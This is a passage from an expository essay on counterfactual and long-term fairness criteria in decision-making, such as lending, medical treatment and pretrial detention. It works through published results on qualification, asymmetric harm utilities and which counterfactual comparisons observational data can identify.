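*Long-Term Fairness Inquiries and Pursuits in Machine Learning* (2024) classes Liu and colleagues' work as performative prediction, in which predictions change the population they are about. It describes later methods that estimate the delayed effects of decisions from subsequent data and use those estimates to adjust the policy. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) gives each person a measure of delayed impact and constrains it directly, and its method can enforce ordinary fairness criteria at the same time. A lender using such a method would need records of what happened to people after earlier decisions, which could take years to collect.

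### Qualification by what could have happened

Blandin and Kash solve the self-fulfilling prophecy problem by changing who counts as qualified. A person is qualified, written $\Gamma = 1$, if some available decision rule would give them a welfare of at least $\tau$ at a cost to the decision-maker of at most $\rho$. In the prison example, 80 people in each group would stay out of trouble if the judge spared them, so all 80 are qualified. Comparing the qualified people in each group reveals the unequal treatment, since the judge spared 100% of them in group A and 75% in group B. $\Gamma$ can serve as a fixed claim differentiator because it doesn't depend on which rule the judge uses.

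Their version of equality of opportunity requires

$$P(W \ge \tau \mid \Gamma = 1, A) = P(W \ge \tau \mid \Gamma = 1, B),$$

where $W$ is a person's welfare. They chose a threshold instead of an average partly because it separates the question of how a decision affects people from the question of what counts as acceptable. For example, the same measure of income could have different thresholds in different places.

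If $W$ is the value of the situation a person ends up in, this again compares expected utilities using a table of ones and zeros, as the corrected sufficientarian criterion does. But in the formal definition, $W$ is a person's *expected* welfare under the decision rule, and the affine form can fail when the rule uses a lottery. Suppose two repayers compete for one loan and $\tau = 4$. Giving the loan to either of them puts one of the two above the threshold. A coin toss gives each an expected utility of 4.50, which puts both above the threshold, though neither would be above it if $\tau$ were 5.

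The planner has to choose two thresholds and estimate how each person would have fared under other decisions. When people affect each other's welfare, the definition can also count more people as qualified than any policy could satisfy. For example, if the credential is worth having only at a value of 0.7 or more, no school can satisfy more than 30% of the population. But each person would be among that 30% under some policy, so everyone is qualified if cost doesn't rule those policies out.

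### Harm and the limits of data

Many people think it is worse for a doctor to kill a patient who would have lived than to fail to save one who would have died. To apply this principle, a planner has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. When a patient dies after treatment, the decision and outcome are the same whether the treatment killed them or they would have died anyway.

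Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang (2022), in *Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities*, therefore assign values to four types of patient. Relative to no treatment, treating a patient is worth:

| | Would survive untreated | Would die untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Would survive treated | $-c$ (harmless) | $u_g - c$ (useful) |
| Would die treated | $-u_l - c$ (harmful) | $-c$ (useless) |

Here $c$ is the cost of treatment, and a planner who follows the principle "do no harm" sets $u_l$ higher than $u_g$. Let $h$ be the share of patients whom treatment would kill and $t$ the increase in the survival rate, which equals the share it would save minus $h$. The value of treatment per patient is

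$$u_g(t + h) - u_l h - c = u_g t + (u_g - u_l)h - c.$$

Welfare is still affine in the policy, since each patient's type is fixed. But nobody can observe $h$, because no patient is both treated and untreated. If $u_g = u_l$, the term containing $h$ disappears and the survival rates are enough. Otherwise, even a perfect randomised trial may not determine the answer.

Suppose 60% of patients survive with a drug and 50% without it. Let $u_g = 1$, $u_l = 1.4$ and $c = 0$. The trial is consistent with all of these cases:

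| Killed by the drug | Saved by the drug | Value of treatment per patient |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | +0.10 |
| 25% | 35% | 0 |
| 40% | 50% | −0.06 |

Ben-Michael and colleagues respond by choosing the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to some alternative. In this example, the choice of alternative determines whether the planner uses the drug. A planner who compares with treating nobody withholds the drug, because using it could lose 0.06. A planner who compares with treating everybody uses it, because withholding it could lose 0.10. A third planner compares each option with whatever would be best if the patients' types were known, and also uses the drug, because the regret is at most 0.06 from using it and at most 0.10 from withholding it.

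It also made a large difference when Ben-Michael and colleagues studied right heart catheterisation, in which doctors insert a diagnostic tube into the artery leading to the lungs. From the records of 5,735 intensive-care patients, they estimated that the procedure raised the death rate within 30 days by 4.5 percentage points on average. Doctors had not assigned the procedure at random, so the estimate depends on the records including everything that influenced both their choice and survival. One kind of rule used the procedure for patients whose predicted chance of surviving two months fell below a cut-off. As the weight on harm rose from half to twice the weight on benefit, the rules that they compared with a fixed policy went from using the procedure on most patients to using it on none. Using it on almost nobody could deny a useful procedure to up to 25% of patients, while using it on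 almost everybody could harm up to 30%.

### Which comparisons can data support?

Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, worked out exactly which concerns about alternative outcomes a planner can act on without such worst-case reasoning. They state their results for losses, which are negative utilities. With two decisions, their condition is that the utility must have the form

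$$u(d; y_0, y_1) = c(y_0,y_1) + w_0(d, y_0) + w_1(d, y_1),$$

where $y_0$ and $y_1$ are the person's outcomes under each decision. The part that depends on the decision has to treat the two outcomes separately. Koch and Imai assume that past decisions depended only on recorded characteristics and chance, and that people of every kind sometimes received each decision. They prove that the data can then identify the difference in expected utility between any two policies if, and only if, the utility has this additive form.

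The "do no harm" utility has this property only when $u_g = u_l$. Suppose that in one population, half the patients would live and half would die whether or not they were treated, while in another, treatment would save half and kill the other half. Both populations have a 50% survival rate with treatment and 50% without. No trial could distinguish them, so a planner who wants to treat only one of them would need information that data can't provide.

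One option is to assume that treatment never makes the outcome worse. Koch and Imai prove that this makes every counterfactual utility additive. In the drug example, the planner could then conclude that treatment saves 10% of patients and kills nobody. But the assumption rules out the harm that the principle is about, so it is of little use to a planner worried about that harm.

The borrowers' table already contains a counterfactual, because the value of a refusal depends on whether the applicant would have repaid. The table is additive because it uses only the outcome with a loan. Koch and Imai show that with two decisions, every additive utility ranks policies in the same way as some utility that depends only on the decision and what actually happened. For example, the borrowers' table, with values 10, −5, −1 and 0, ranks policies in the same way as a table that assigns 11 to a repaid loan,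 −5 to a default and 0 to every refusal. So with two decisions, the counterfactual concerns that data can identify produce no policy rankings that a utility without counterfactuals couldn't also produce.

They can still matter for comparing groups, because tables that rank policies the same way can imply different gaps between groups. For the borrowers' table, an analyst can calculate the difference from the number of people who would repay, but in other cases the data don't reveal it. One example is regret, the amount by which a person's outcome falls short of the best they could have had. Average regret is 0 in the population where treatment makes no difference to anyone, but treating everyone gives an average regret of 0.50 in the population where treatment saves half and kills half. The survival rates are enough to identify which policy minimises regret within each group, but not to compare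 regret between groups, which an egalitarian planner needs to do.

To measure a group's welfare level as well, the utility must meet a stricter condition: the term $c(y_0,y_1)$ can be set to zero. In the two-by-two case, a full counterfactual table has eight entries, one for each combination of a decision and a type of person. Planners can choose seven of them freely if they only want to rank policies, but only six if they also want to measure each group's welfare level.

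With three or more decisions, additive utilities can express concerns that no ordinary table can. Koch and Imai give the example of a judge who can release an arrested person, release them under supervision or detain them until trial. The judge wants to prevent crime but regrets being harsher than necessary. In their numerical illustration, 40% of people would commit no crime if released, 45% would commit none under supervision, and detention prevents all crime. A crime costs 1, supervision 0.03 and detention 0.30. Detention adds a regret of $r$ for each milder option that would have prevented crime, and unnecessary supervision adds a tenth of that. The expected losses are

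$$\begin{aligned}
\text{release:}&\quad 0.60\\
\text{supervise:}&\quad 0.55 + 0.03 + 0.04r\\
\text{detain:}&\quad 0.30 + 0.85r.
\end{aligned}$$

The judge should detain everyone if $r$ is below about 0.35, supervise everyone if it is between 0.35 and 0.50, and release everyone if it is above 0.50. The calculation requires only the crime rate under each decision. If the judge wanted an extra penalty for releasing people whom supervision would have kept from crime, those rates would no longer be enough, because the penalty depends on what the same person would do if released and if supervised.
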